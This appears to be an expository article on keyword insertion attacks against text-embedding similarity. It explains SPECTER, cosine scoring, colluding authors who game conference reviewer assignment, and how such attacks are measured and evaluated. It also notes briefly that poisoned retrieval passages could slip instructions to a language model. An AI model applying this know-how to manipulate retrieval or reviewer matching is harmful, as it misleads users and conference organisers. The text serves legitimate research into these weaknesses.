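# Keyword insertion as an attack on text-embedding similarity

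## How an embedding score is computed and what keyword insertion is

Keyword insertion is an attack on software that compares texts by their content. Many search engines and matching systems use a neural network, the encoder, to turn each text into a list of numbers, its embedding. Two texts count as similar when their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. To make one text (the edited text) score as similar to another (the target text), an attacker can add a few well-chosen words to the edited text. These words often come from the target text, and they can raise the score even when they mean something different in the edited text.

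The best-documented case comes from machine-learning conferences, whose organisers use embeddings to match thousands of submitted papers to reviewers. In *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024) simulated authors who reword an abstract so that the software picks a reviewer colluding with them, and the attempts mostly succeeded. This section illustrates the computation with one abstract from their study, for a paper on gradient clipping (a step in training neural networks on private data).

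### From an abstract to an embedding

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps common words whole but may split a rare one, such as "hyperparameters", into two or three pieces. SPECTER, the encoder that Hsieh and colleagues attacked and the most widely used at these conferences, takes only a paper's title and abstract as input. *SPECTER* (Cohan, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) describes a design that puts a special token, which stands for no word, before the title and another between the title and the abstract.

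Each token starts with a vector that reflects only the token and its position, so "flow" starts with much the same numbers in a paper on rivers as in a paper on training pipelines. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (twelve in the standard size of BERT, the language model whose architecture SPECTER shares). In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention mixes some of the content of the other tokens' vectors into each token's vector. By the last layer, the vector for "flow" reflects the words around it and so, in principle, the sense in which the author used it.

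What comes out is one vector per token, a couple of hundred for a typical title and abstract. Pooling turns them into a single vector. Mean pooling takes their average: with $n$ tokens and final vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the embedding is

$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i .$$

The main alternative uses only the final vector of the special token at the front. That token has no meaning of its own, but attention mixes information from all the other tokens into its vector. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tested both methods and a third, which takes the largest value in each coordinate, and made the mean the default. SPECTER uses the special token's vector, which has 768 numbers however long the abstract is.

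The pooling method affects how an added word can change the embedding. Under mean pooling, the word's own vector is part of the average, and the word also changes its neighbours' vectors through attention. In SPECTER, an added word can change the embedding only through attention.

### Cosine similarity

The usual score for two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}} .$$

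The numerator is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For example, suppose two embeddings have only three numbers each, $a = (1, 2, 2)$ and $b = (2, 1, 2)$. The products sum to $2 + 2 + 4 = 8$, and each vector has length $\sqrt{9} = 3$, so the score is $8/9$, or about 0.89, which is an angle of about 27 degrees. Doubling every number in $a$ would not change the score, because the numerator and denominator would both double. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and vectors that point in opposite directions score −1.

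The formula does not tie a score such as 0.89 to a fixed amount of shared meaning. Most systems use the scores to rank candidates, so an attacker's text only has to score higher than the other candidates, by any margin.

### How training gives the angle a meaning

Whether a small angle indicates related content depends on the encoder's training. Reimers and Gurevych compared cosine scores with human ratings of sentence similarity on seven datasets. Before BERT had any training for this purpose, the special token's vector gave an average rank correlation of only 0.29 with the human ratings, and the mean of the token vectors gave 0.55. After training on about a million labelled sentence pairs, their standard-size encoder reached 0.75.

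For SPECTER the training signal was citation. Cohan and colleagues started from SciBERT, a version of BERT adapted to scientific text, and trained it on triples: a query paper $Q$, a paper $P^+$ that it cites and a paper $P^-$ that it does not cite. For each triple the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$L = \max\{\,d(Q, P^+) - d(Q, P^-) + 1,\; 0\,\},$$

where $d$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two embeddings. Suppose the cited paper lies at distance 3 from the query paper and the uncited one at distance 3.4. The loss is then 0.6, and training shifts the encoder's weights so as to widen the gap. Once the uncited paper lies at least 1 further away than the cited one, the loss is zero and the triple has no more effect.

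The training set contained about 684,000 triples, built from about 146,000 query papers. For most triples, Cohan and colleagues picked the uncited paper at random from the whole collection. For the rest, they chose "hard negatives", papers that the query paper does not cite but that one of its references does. Including these made the embeddings more accurate. Vocabulary is presumably almost enough to tell a paper on gradient clipping from one on hepatitis, but a hard negative shares much of the query paper's vocabulary.

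Citation therefore serves as a proxy for relatedness throughout, and no person judged whether two abstracts were about the same thing. The abstracts were written for ordinary publication, so few if any can have contained words borrowed from an unrelated paper to change a score. The loss therefore did not directly train the encoder to discount such words. The encoder may still discount them, but that would have to be tested by experiment.

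SPECTER's training and use differ slightly, because training used distances between vectors and conferences score with the cosine. The two measures give the same order for vectors scaled to length 1, since $\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$, but they can disagree for unscaled vectors. Cohan and colleagues tried a normalised cosine as the training distance and got worse results.

Once trained, SPECTER needs no citations to embed a paper, so it can embed new submissions. A submission's embedding therefore depends only on text that its authors wrote.

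### Retrievers and re-rankers

The main advantage of comparing separate embeddings is speed. Reimers and Gurevych calculated how long it takes to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. A model that reads two sentences together and scores the pair has to run once for each of the 49,995,000 pairs, which takes about 65 hours on 2019 hardware. Computing 10,000 embeddings took about 5 seconds, and comparing them by cosine similarity took about 0.01 seconds.

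Search systems often work in two stages. A dense retriever embeds every document in advance, embeds the query when it arrives, and ranks the documents by similarity. A re-ranker then takes a short list and reads the query together with each document to score the pair again. Reading the two together tends to be more accurate. When Reimers and Gurevych tested models on arguments about a topic absent from the training data, the model that compared separate embeddings scored about 7 correlation points lower than the model that read both texts together. They attributed the gap to attention, which can directly compare words across the two texts.

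A re-ranker has no separate embedding for an attacker to move, so fooling one with inserted keywords is weak evidence about cosine scores. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested embedding models, re-rankers, and large language models that grade relevance on request, and reported the results separately. Several other studies cover only re-rankers.

### Where the scores decide something

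In search, the score determines which pages a person sees first. In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever uses the score to select passages for a language model's prompt, so a document with an inflated score can influence the model's answer. Tamber and Lin point out that an attacker could use this to advertise, spread misinformation, or slip instructions to the model.

In reviewer assignment, the software compares the submission with each of a reviewer's recent papers, by default the latest ten, and combines the similarities into one score for the reviewer. If two papers score 0.9 and 0.7 against the submission, the mean is 0.8 and the maximum is 0.9. This score aggregation is separate from the pooling inside the encoder, although Hsieh and colleagues also call it "pooling". An optimisation program then picks the assignment with the highest scores overall, within limits on workload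 and conflicts of interest.

Venues often combine text similarity with other information, such as reviewers' bids for papers they would like to read and the subject areas that authors and reviewers declare. But bidding is easy to game, and some venues, including CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, have dropped it for that reason. Without bids, the decision depends more on the text scores, which organisers had generally assumed to be hard to manipulate. Hsieh and colleagues list NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the main machine-learning conferences, among the venues that use SPECTER.

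### What counts as keyword insertion

Keyword insertion means adding chosen words to a text to raise its similarity score against a target text. In the gradient-clipping example, the target was a paper on transfer learning that uses "manifold" as a geometrical term. The edited abstract describes the importance of data privacy as increasing "manifold", meaning a great deal. The sentence is grammatical and true to the abstract's own paper, but it has nothing to do with geometry.

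The words can come from a search or from a fixed rule. Hsieh and colleagues used greedy search, which chooses one word at a time, always the one that raises the score most. Tamber and Lin put the query's own words, minus stop words such as "the", into an unrelated passage, and called this keyword injection. Both methods count as keyword insertion, but adding whole sentences about the target's subject does not. Attackers may well do both, as Hsieh and colleagues did. They also let the reviewer choose which past papers the software would see, so their success rates measure the combined effect of all three.

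*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), found that attacks on text models more commonly replace words than add them. In synonym replacement, the attacker swaps a word for another of similar meaning, usually to make a classifier mislabel a text that people would still label correctly. A misspelling attack has the same aim but uses errors a person might make, such as "acheive" for "achieve". Keyword insertion leaves most of the original words in place and adds keywords to raise the text's similarity score with one particular text.

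Hidden text is also different, because the reader never sees it. Google's spam policies give the example of white text on a white background, and earlier attacks on reviewer assignment altered the fonts in a PDF so that the software extracted words that did not appear on the page. Anyone caught hiding text has no innocent explanation, while an author who wrote "manifold" for "a great deal" can call it an ordinary word choice.

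The basic idea is older than embeddings. Early search engines scored a page largely by how often the query's words occurred in it, so site owners repeated popular search terms, a practice that became known as keyword stuffing. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina) describes it as one of many techniques for getting pages ranked higher than they deserve, and Google's policies still forbid it. By the mid-2000s researchers were also studying how to get messages past simple spam filters. Neural text classifiers later proved vulnerable to small edits. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) changed single characters. Turning "mood" into "mooP" in a story about Soweto moved a news classifier from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a synonym-replacement attack that cut a BERT classifier's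 accuracy on film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used a second language model to propose replacements that fit the context, and cut accuracy on the same task to 11.4% with fewer words changed and less than half as many queries to the classifier. Hsieh and colleagues name these three papers as the inspiration for their keyword insertion.

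### White-box and black-box access

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can compute anything the model computes. An attacker with black-box access can at most observe outputs. Jin and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the architecture nor the training data but can submit texts and see the predictions with their confidence scores. Tamber and Lin's keyword injection requires even less, since the attacker needs only a good guess at the words of the query.

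An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients, which greatly reduce trial and error. HotFlip uses one forward and one backward pass through the classifier to estimate the effect of every possible single-character change, while a black-box attacker would have to try the changes one by one. In tests by Ebrahimi and colleagues, the gradient attacker did far more damage than one who queried the classifier with random changes. The estimates are approximate, and Roth and colleagues describe attacks that use them to shortlist changes and then check each candidate exactly.

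SPECTER's weights are free to download, so any attacker has white-box access. Greedy search needs only the model's scores, not its gradients, so it would work just as well against a closed model that returned its scores. Having the weights lets an author score any number of drafts without sending the conference anything. However, the author doesn't have the list of this year's reviewers, and so doesn't know what scores a draft has to beat. Hsieh and colleagues therefore had their simulated attackers practise on the previous year's list, which many conferences publish.

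## How the studies measure an attack

The similarity score alone does not show whether an edit raised it enough to matter. Researchers therefore use several measures, which can give very different impressions of the same attack. In the invented example below, a search system ranks ten passages for one query. The attacker edits one passage at a time, leaving the other nine in their original form, and each edit adds 0.04 to the edited passage's cosine similarity to the query.

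| Passage | Score before | Natural rank | Score after | Manipulated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| B | 0.85 | 2 | 0.89 | 2 |
| C | 0.82 | 3 | 0.86 | 2 |
| D | 0.80 | 4 | 0.84 | 3 |
| E | 0.79 | 5 | 0.83 | 3 |
| F | 0.79 | 5 | 0.83 | 3 |
| G | 0.78 | 7 | 0.82 | 3 |
| H | 0.77 | 8 | 0.81 | 4 |
| I | 0.72 | 9 | 0.76 | 9 |
| J | 0.64 | 10 | 0.68 | 10 |

A passage's natural rank is its position before the attack, and its manipulated rank is its position afterwards. Passages E and F have equal scores, so they share rank 5 and the next passage takes rank 7. Hsieh and colleagues treat ties the same way.

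### Change in score and change in rank

The simplest measure is the change in score. This is 0.04 for every passage in the table, but A, B, I and J keep the same positions. Score changes are also hard to compare between models. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) inserted single words into passages to fool re-rankers, and their best attack raised the score by as much as 1.6 on average. For a cosine, that would be most of the range from −1 to 1, but re-rankers use a different scale.

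The change in rank shows how many competitors the edited text overtook. G and H each rise four places, and the mean over all ten passages is 1.4. A few bad failures can dominate a mean of ranks. When Hsieh and colleagues attacked from rank 1001, the mean rank after manipulation was about 16, although two thirds of the attacks ended in the top five.

In reviewer assignment, the edited text is the submission and the candidates are the reviewers, so a single edit changes every reviewer's score, whereas editing a passage in search changes only that passage's score. If an added phrase raised every reviewer's score by 0.04, the ranking would stay the same. To move up, the colluding reviewer has to gain more than the rivals do, so a higher score for that reviewer is weak evidence of a successful attack unless the study also recomputes the rivals' scores.

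### Why a small gain in score can be a large gain in rank

Passages C to H all lie within 0.05 of one another, which is why the same small gain lifts G and H so far. More generally, suppose there are $N$ candidates and $f(s)$ is the density of their scores around $s$. A candidate at $s$ that gains a small amount $\delta$ overtakes roughly

$$N \, f(s)\, \delta$$

others. The NeurIPS 2023 data of Hsieh and colleagues contain 7,900 reviewers. If 5% of them scored between 0.80 and 0.81 for some paper (an invented figure), a gain of 0.01 could carry a reviewer past 395 people.

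Hsieh and colleagues plotted how real scores fall with rank. For each of 3,218 papers, they ranked every reviewer who was not an author, then averaged the scores at each rank. The curve drops steeply at both ends and gently in between, so most reviewers have similar scores in the middle of the ranking, where a small gain moves a reviewer up many places. The scores of the few best-matched reviewers are further apart, so each further place takes a larger gain. In the table, B gains as much as G but stays second because A leads B by 0.05.

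A large gain in rank may have no practical effect. OpenReview, a platform that many conferences use to manage submissions, sets a reviewer's similarity to a paper to zero if the reviewer ranks below 100th for that paper, so rising from rank 3,000 to rank 1,000 would change nothing. Hsieh and colleagues started most of their tests at rank 101, just outside this cut-off.

Two reviewers who start at the same rank can need very different increases in similarity score to reach first place. A paper in a niche field may have few close matches, so its 101st reviewer may score much lower than the 101st reviewer for a paper on a popular subject. Among the fully automatic attacks from rank 101, 56% reached first place when the starting score was in the lowest quarter for that rank, compared with 86% when it was in the highest quarter.

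### Success rates

The top-k success rate is the share of attacks that bring the chosen candidate into the first $k$ places. Seven passages in the table start outside the top three, and four of them (D, E, F and G) reach it, for a top-3 success rate of 57%. Counting A, B and C, which started there, would raise the rate to 70%. The top-5 rate is 50%, since G and H reach the top five but I and J do not, and the top-1 rate is zero.

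Hsieh and colleagues report the rates for $k$ = 1, 3 and 5, because most conference papers get three to six reviewers. A top-$k$ rate counts a near miss as a complete failure, so H, at rank 4, counts the same as J in the top-3 figure. A high rank does not guarantee an assignment, because the simulations left out workload limits and conflicts of interest.

Karmakar and colleagues define success more loosely, as any rise in rank. By that definition, the success rate in the table is 60%, although no passage rises to first place. Their best one-word attack succeeded up to 91% of the time and raised passages by an average of 13 places in a shortlist of 100. Neither number measures how many passages reached the first few results. The better attack can also depend on which of the two measures is used. On one re-ranker, an earlier multi-word attack called PRADA succeeded more often (70% versus 65%),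 but the one-word attack raised passages slightly further on average.

An attack's overall success rate depends on where the attacked passages started in the ranking. In the table, all three passages that start at rank 4 or 5 reach the top three, but only one of the four that start lower does. Hsieh and colleagues therefore report separate rates for starting ranks 20, 101, 501 and 1001. Karmakar and colleagues divide their shortlist into blocks of ten and find that passages at ranks 40 to 80 are the easiest to promote. They suggest that passages near the top already have about as high a score as they can get, while those near the bottom are too far from the query for one word to help. Crowding may also contribute, since a passage whose neighbours have similar scores needs only a small rise in score to count as a success.

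Studies that insert whole documents into a search collection instead measure how often an inserted document ranks near the top of the results. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) added 10 or 50 machine-made passages to collections of millions and counted the share of test queries for which at least one of them reached the top 20. Suppose an attacker inserts two passages and tests four queries. If the first passage reaches the top 20 for queries 1 and 2, and the second for queries 2 and 3, the success rate is 75%, although each passage works for only half the queries.

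This rate depends heavily on how many passages the attacker may insert. For the embedding model BGE-M3 on the HotpotQA question set, it rose from 23% with 10 passages to 55% with 50. Each passage was a string of 50 tokens, often fragments of words from several languages. A person would spot these passages at once, but the rate does not measure how easy they are to detect.

### How much of the text changed

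Studies report the percentage of tokens changed to show how light an attack is. Adding ten one-token words to a 200-token abstract is a 5% change. The same edit is a larger share of a shorter text, as Li and colleagues point out in their tests of reworded queries. Queries average 6 words in one of their datasets and 17.6 in another, so changing one word alters about 17% of a typical query in the first and 6% in the second. Li and colleagues think this may partly explain why paraphrasing did much more damage on the dataset with short queries.

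The percentage also counts "manifold" and "Riemannian" equally, as one added word each, even though only "manifold" has an everyday meaning. A limit on keywords can also understate how much text was added. Hsieh and colleagues allowed up to ten keywords per abstract, but their method may add a phrase or sentence to hold a keyword, and those extra words do not count towards the ten.

### The comparisons a sound test needs

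To isolate the effect of an edit, a study has to compare the edited and unedited abstracts against the same past paper chosen by the reviewer. In the simulations by Hsieh and colleagues, the reviewer's choice of past paper led to a rise from rank 101 into the top five 41% of the time, even with no change to the abstract.

A second baseline adds the same number of random words. Any insertion changes the embedding somewhat, so this comparison is needed to tell how much the choice of words contributed. Random words from a general dictionary would test whether any addition helps, while random words from the target text would test whether the search does better than copying target words at random. Neither Hsieh and colleagues nor Karmakar and colleagues reports a random-word baseline.

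When a language model inserts the keywords, it may also change the style of the whole text, so a paraphrase without the added keywords is a useful control. In their test with human readers, Hsieh and colleagues had the model paraphrase the control abstracts too, so that readers were not simply comparing machine prose with human prose. A paraphrase would also be a good control for the similarity scores. One step of the attack generates five versions of an abstract and keeps the one closest to the target. Embeddings are sensitive enough to wording that five paraphrases without the added keywords would probably differ in score as well, so a fair control would also keep the closest of five.

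An attack should be tested on different data from the data used to tune it. Hsieh and colleagues chose their settings, such as the number of keywords per batch, on papers and reviewers from NeurIPS 2022 and measured success on NeurIPS 2023. They mistakenly tuned the attack for the human-reader test on the 2023 data. They argue that this did little harm because that test measured readers' reactions rather than success rates, and their argument seems right. Li and colleagues also built their passages from one set of queries and tested them on another.

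Finally, a success rate needs a standard error, which estimates how much the rate would vary from one sample of attacks to the next. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent attacks it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

Hsieh and colleagues carried out 25 attacks in which a person did the editing. With that sample size, a success rate of 75% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Their largest automatic test had 300 attacks, which would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points at the same success rate. The standard error formula is unreliable when every attack succeeds, because it then gives an error of zero even for a very small sample.

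The formula also assumes that attacks are independent, but attacks on passages for the same query are all affected by that query's peculiarities. Karmakar and colleagues used 43 queries in one test and 54 in another, and give no error estimates. Repeating the whole attack shows a different kind of variation, caused by random choices in building it. Li and colleagues ran everything five times. For Contriever, an older embedding model, one success rate averaged 49%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between runs.

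### Checking that the meaning is unchanged

If an edit changes what a text is about, the new similarity score may be correct, so most studies check that the edit preserved the meaning. They usually embed the original and edited texts with a second encoder, often the Universal Sentence Encoder, and accept the edit if the cosine similarity is above a threshold. Karmakar and colleagues do not set a threshold, but they report similarities of about 0.97 for their one-word edits as a sign that the passages kept their meaning.

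A similarity of 0.97 under a second encoder is weak evidence that an insertion preserved a passage's meaning, because the second encoder may share the weakness under test. If one encoder responds to a word without regard to its sense, another of similar design may do the same. Almost any one-word change to a long passage might also leave the similarity that high, including the insertion of "not".

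Researchers first examined the check closely in work on synonym-replacement attacks such as TextFooler. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. They advised against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes whenever only a few words differ. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, below the 4 that meant "agree". When they raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. They also found that TextFooler had looked stronger than an older attack because its constraints were looser. Under the same constraints, the older attack had the better search method.

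*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) extended the criticism to four attacks. Crowd workers rated individual word swaps from 1 to 7, and a swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). When workers saw the swaps in context, only about 24% of TextFooler's scored above 5. BAE, another of the four attacks, had the strictest similarity threshold (0.936) and the lowest average human rating (1.85).

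Most attacks swap several words, and Hauser and colleagues required every swap to be valid. If a share $q$ of swaps is valid and a fraction $p(i)$ of attacks swap $i$ words, the share of valid attacks is about

$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i .$$

With $q = 0.24$, an attack that swaps two words has a 5.8% chance of being valid, and one that swaps three has a 1.4% chance. Hauser and colleagues concluded that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve the meaning. The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent, which they acknowledge is false. They expected the true share of valid attacks to be even lower, partly because readers are less forgiving of several changes than of one. But the true share could also be higher if some texts are easier to edit than others, because valid swaps would then cluster in the same attacks. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though the low ratings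 for single swaps do not depend on the formula.

Hauser and colleagues also found that TextFooler misapplied its cosine threshold of 0.878 by comparing each new version with the previous version instead of the original. The threshold allows an angle of about 29 degrees per step, so two steps in the same direction could reach 57 degrees, a cosine of 0.54. When they compared every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news articles and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. The similarity score was still somewhat useful, since swaps with higher scores were more likely to satisfy the human judges.

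Chiang and Lee (2022) later looked at why the swaps were so poor. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, they examined 26,600 swaps made by an attack that takes synonyms from a dictionary database. About 75% used a synonym for the wrong sense of the word, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". They also found that similarity thresholds do not reliably filter out such swaps. To improve the similarity check, *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested a new sentence encoder against two existing similarity measures and used human ratings to judge the results.

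The figure of 96% to 99% does not apply to keyword insertion. A synonym attack has to preserve what a sentence says, so it fails if it puts in a word with the wrong sense. An inserted keyword can take on a different sense and still leave the edited text true. Studies of keyword insertion still need human judges and a precise question. For a conference, the question would be whether the edited abstract has become more relevant to the reviewer's paper. Hsieh and colleagues instead required edited abstracts to be coherent and consistent with the paper they summarize. A person enforced these rules in the 25 attacks edited by hand, but in the automatic attacks the language model was only instructed to follow them. An abstract can satisfy both rules and still have moved closer to the reviewer's subject, especially if the attack added a sentence about it. In that case, part of the higher score would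 be deserved.

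## Analysis: why one added word moves the score

Adding a word changes a text's embedding, and the score rises if the change turns the embedding towards the target's. The conditions for this are easiest to see in a simplified encoder that uses mean pooling and gives each token a fixed vector, regardless of the surrounding words. Real encoders are more complicated, but several studies have measured how closely they match this behaviour.

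### The condition for a rise

Let $v$ be the embedding of the edited text before the attack, which is the mean of its $n$ token vectors. Let $q$ be the embedding of the target text and $w$ the vector of the added word. After the insertion, the mean is

$$\frac{n v + w}{n+1} .$$

The cosine ignores length, so this vector scores the same as $v + w/n$, the original embedding plus a small step in the direction of $w$. The new score is

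$$\cos\!\left(v + \tfrac{w}{n},\, q\right) = \frac{v \cdot q + \frac{1}{n}\, w \cdot q}{\left\|v + \frac{w}{n}\right\| \, \|q\|} .$$

The word affects both parts of the fraction. It adds its own product with the target to the numerator, and it changes the length of the embedding in the denominator. For large $n$, that length grows by a factor of about $1 + (v \cdot w)/(n\|v\|^2)$. Substituting this and dropping terms of order $1/n^2$ gives the change in score:

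$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\|w\|}{\|v\|}\,\Big[\cos(w,q) - \cos(v,q)\,\cos(v,w)\Big] .$$

To first order, then, the score rises when

$$\cos(w,q) > \cos(v,q)\,\cos(v,w) .$$

If both cosines on the right are positive and below 1, their product is smaller than either of them. The word therefore doesn't have to be closer to the target than the text already is.

The part of $w$ that points along $v$ only makes the embedding longer, which doesn't affect the cosine. The rest of $w$, which is perpendicular to $v$, turns the embedding. The score rises if the embedding turns towards $q$, even when $w$ as a whole points somewhere else.

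As an illustration with invented numbers, take a text of 50 tokens whose embedding has length 1 and scores 0.7 against the target. The added word has a vector of length 2, a cosine of 0.5 with the text and a cosine of 0.6 with the target. The word is further from the target than the text is, but 0.6 is well above the threshold of $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$. The exact new score is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.7 + 2 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{50^2 + 2 \times 50 \times 1 + 2^2}} = \frac{36.2}{51.03} \approx 0.709 .$$

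Ten copies of the word raise the score to 0.753. More copies help until there are about 16, when the score peaks at 0.757. After that the word starts to crowd out the rest of the text. From 68 copies on, the score is below the original 0.7, and it slowly approaches 0.6, the word's own cosine with the target. (Some real tokens, known as sticky tokens, pull almost any two texts towards one value when repeated.)

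The factor in front of the bracket scales the effect of an added word, and it is smaller for long texts. In a text of 200 tokens, the same word would raise the score only to 0.702, and ten copies would raise it to 0.721. The factor also increases with the length of $w$ relative to $v$. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles have a mean of length 0.71. An added word should therefore change the direction of the mean more in a text whose token vectors point in many directions than in one whose token vectors nearly align.

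### Words that help against every target

A word can meet the condition without being especially related to the target. Suppose an encoder gives unrelated vectors a cosine of about 0.5, so that all three cosines in the condition are 0.5. The score still rises, because 0.5 is greater than 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.25. The word moves the text towards the directions that all the encoder's vectors share, which makes the text more similar to almost every other vector.

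Such a word can be enough in search, but in reviewer assignment it raises the rivals' scores as well. If the colluding reviewer's paper has embedding $q_1$, a rival's paper has embedding $q_2$, and both start with the same score, the colluder moves ahead exactly when

$$\cos(w, q_1) > \cos(w, q_2) .$$

The best keyword is therefore one that sets the colluder's paper apart from the rivals' papers. A word common throughout machine learning, such as "training", would barely move the score, while "manifold" might move it a lot if few of the rivals work on geometry. If each word has a fixed vector, "manifold" would have the same effect whether it meant a surface or "many".

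### Where the derivation stops holding

Token vectors in a real encoder are not fixed, because of self-attention. If the added word shifts the final vector of token $i$ by $\delta_i$, the new embedding points in the direction of

$$n v + w + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i .$$

Each shift may be small, but the $n$ shifts can add up. In the 50-token example, shifts of length 0.04 in the same direction would sum to a vector of length 2, the same length as $w$. Attention could therefore double the word's effect if the shifts point the same way as $w$, or cancel it if they point the opposite way. In a BERT-style encoder, the insertion also moves every later token by one position, which changes those tokens' input vectors.

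The derivation fits SPECTER even less well, because SPECTER takes its embedding from one special token instead of averaging token vectors. Many newer models don't average either. Li and colleagues note that retrievers built from large language models typically use the last token's vector.

A more general version of the condition applies to these models. If an insertion changes the embedding by a small vector $d$, then to first order the score rises when $\cos(d,q) > \cos(v,q)\cos(v,d)$. But $d$ depends on the whole text and on where the word goes, so an attacker can't look it up in a list of word vectors and has to run the encoder on each candidate edit. This is one reason these attacks involve a search.

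### Informative words weigh more

In the derivation, a word with a longer vector moves the embedding further. *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* (Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect technical terms to have more influence than common words. The paper studies contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. SPECTER is trained similarly, on cited and uncited papers.

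They measured how informative a word is by how much it reveals about the other words in its sentence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(w) = \sum_x P(x \mid w)\,\log \frac{P(x \mid w)}{P(x)} ,$$

where $w$ now stands for the word itself, $P(x)$ is the overall frequency of word $x$, and $P(x \mid w)$ is its frequency in sentences that contain $w$. Knowing that a sentence contains "the" reveals almost nothing about the rest of it, while "NLP" (natural language processing) reveals a good deal.

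They then estimated how much each word contributed to the sentence embedding and compared this with its $\mathrm{KL}$ value. In BERT's special token, the $\mathrm{KL}$ values explained none of the variation in the words' contributions before training and 32% after one kind of contrastive training. For all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used sentence encoder with mean pooling, the share rose from under 1% to 22%. For BERT with mean pooling, it stayed at about 24%, although the contributions rose twice as steeply with $\mathrm{KL}$ after training.

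By this account, "Riemannian" should move an embedding more than "important" does. The evidence is suggestive, but most of the variation remains unexplained, and Kurita and colleagues did not test retrieval models. They also argue mathematically that contrastive training produces this weighting, but they leave out attention and use the inner product instead of the cosine.

### Dividing the score among pairs of tokens

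A similarity score depends on two texts, so a natural question is which tokens in one text match which tokens in the other. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, found a way to divide the score into a table with one cell for each pair of tokens. ("Siamese" means that the same encoder processes both texts.)

The method compares each text with a blank reference text of the same length, made of padding tokens. It moves in small steps from the blank text's vectors to the real text's vectors, and at each step computes how sensitive the embedding is to each input number. Averaging over the steps gives a matrix $J_a$ for text $a$ and $J_b$ for text $b$. If $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the blank references, the score is

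$$f(a,b) = \sum_{i,j} (a - r_a)_i \,\big(J_a^{\top} J_b\big)_{ij}\, (b - r_b)_j ,$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the individual numbers in the two inputs. Adding up the terms that belong to the same two tokens gives one cell of the table. The cells sum to the score, apart from a small numerical error that shrinks as the number of steps grows.

Möller and colleagues applied this to 1,000 pairs of sentences. The largest 5% of the cells added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, which is possible because many cells are negative and cancel others. They needed at least 78% of the cells to recover the score to within a standard deviation of 5%. A few matches can therefore dominate a score, which keyword insertion depends on. However, the strongest match alone doesn't predict how much an added word will change the total.

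The tables also don't fully separate a word from its context. Accurate attributions to the input words took too much computation in the best model, so Möller and colleagues mostly worked with token vectors from deeper layers, such as layer nine. By those layers, attention has already mixed in content from the surrounding words.

Another drawback of the 2023 method is that it requires changes to the encoder and further training. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024) developed an approximate version for unmodified models in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*. A survey, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), describes the approximation as correlating "sufficiently" with the exact method, which seems generous for some uses. The rank correlation between the two was 0.81 in layer eleven for sentence pairs that scored above 0.75, but 0.40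 in layer nine for pairs above 0.5. The two methods did not agree for very dissimilar texts, and an attacker may well start with dissimilar texts.

### The same word in two unrelated sentences

In the 2024 study, Möller and colleagues used ordinary similarity scores, which don't depend on the approximation, to compare the sentence "A puppy was born in X" and the question "How many hurricanes occur in X each year?", with the same place name in both. The unmodified encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, gave scores above 0.3 when the place was Auckland, Cambodia or Granville, but only 0.19 for Europe and 0.13 for the USA. The sentences are equally unrelated whichever place is used, so the choice of shared word alone changed the score by more than 0.17, and an attacker would evidently gain much more from some shared words than from others.

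To check this on a larger scale, they took over 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora and recorded the contribution of each word that appeared in both questions of a pair. Place names such as Kerala and Pune ranked near the top, along with "anger", "boredom", "hacking" and "furniture", and punctuation ranked at the bottom. Each word's contribution varied little from pair to pair, as fixed word vectors would produce. The word rankings were also similar in the exact and unmodified models, with a correlation of 0.81.

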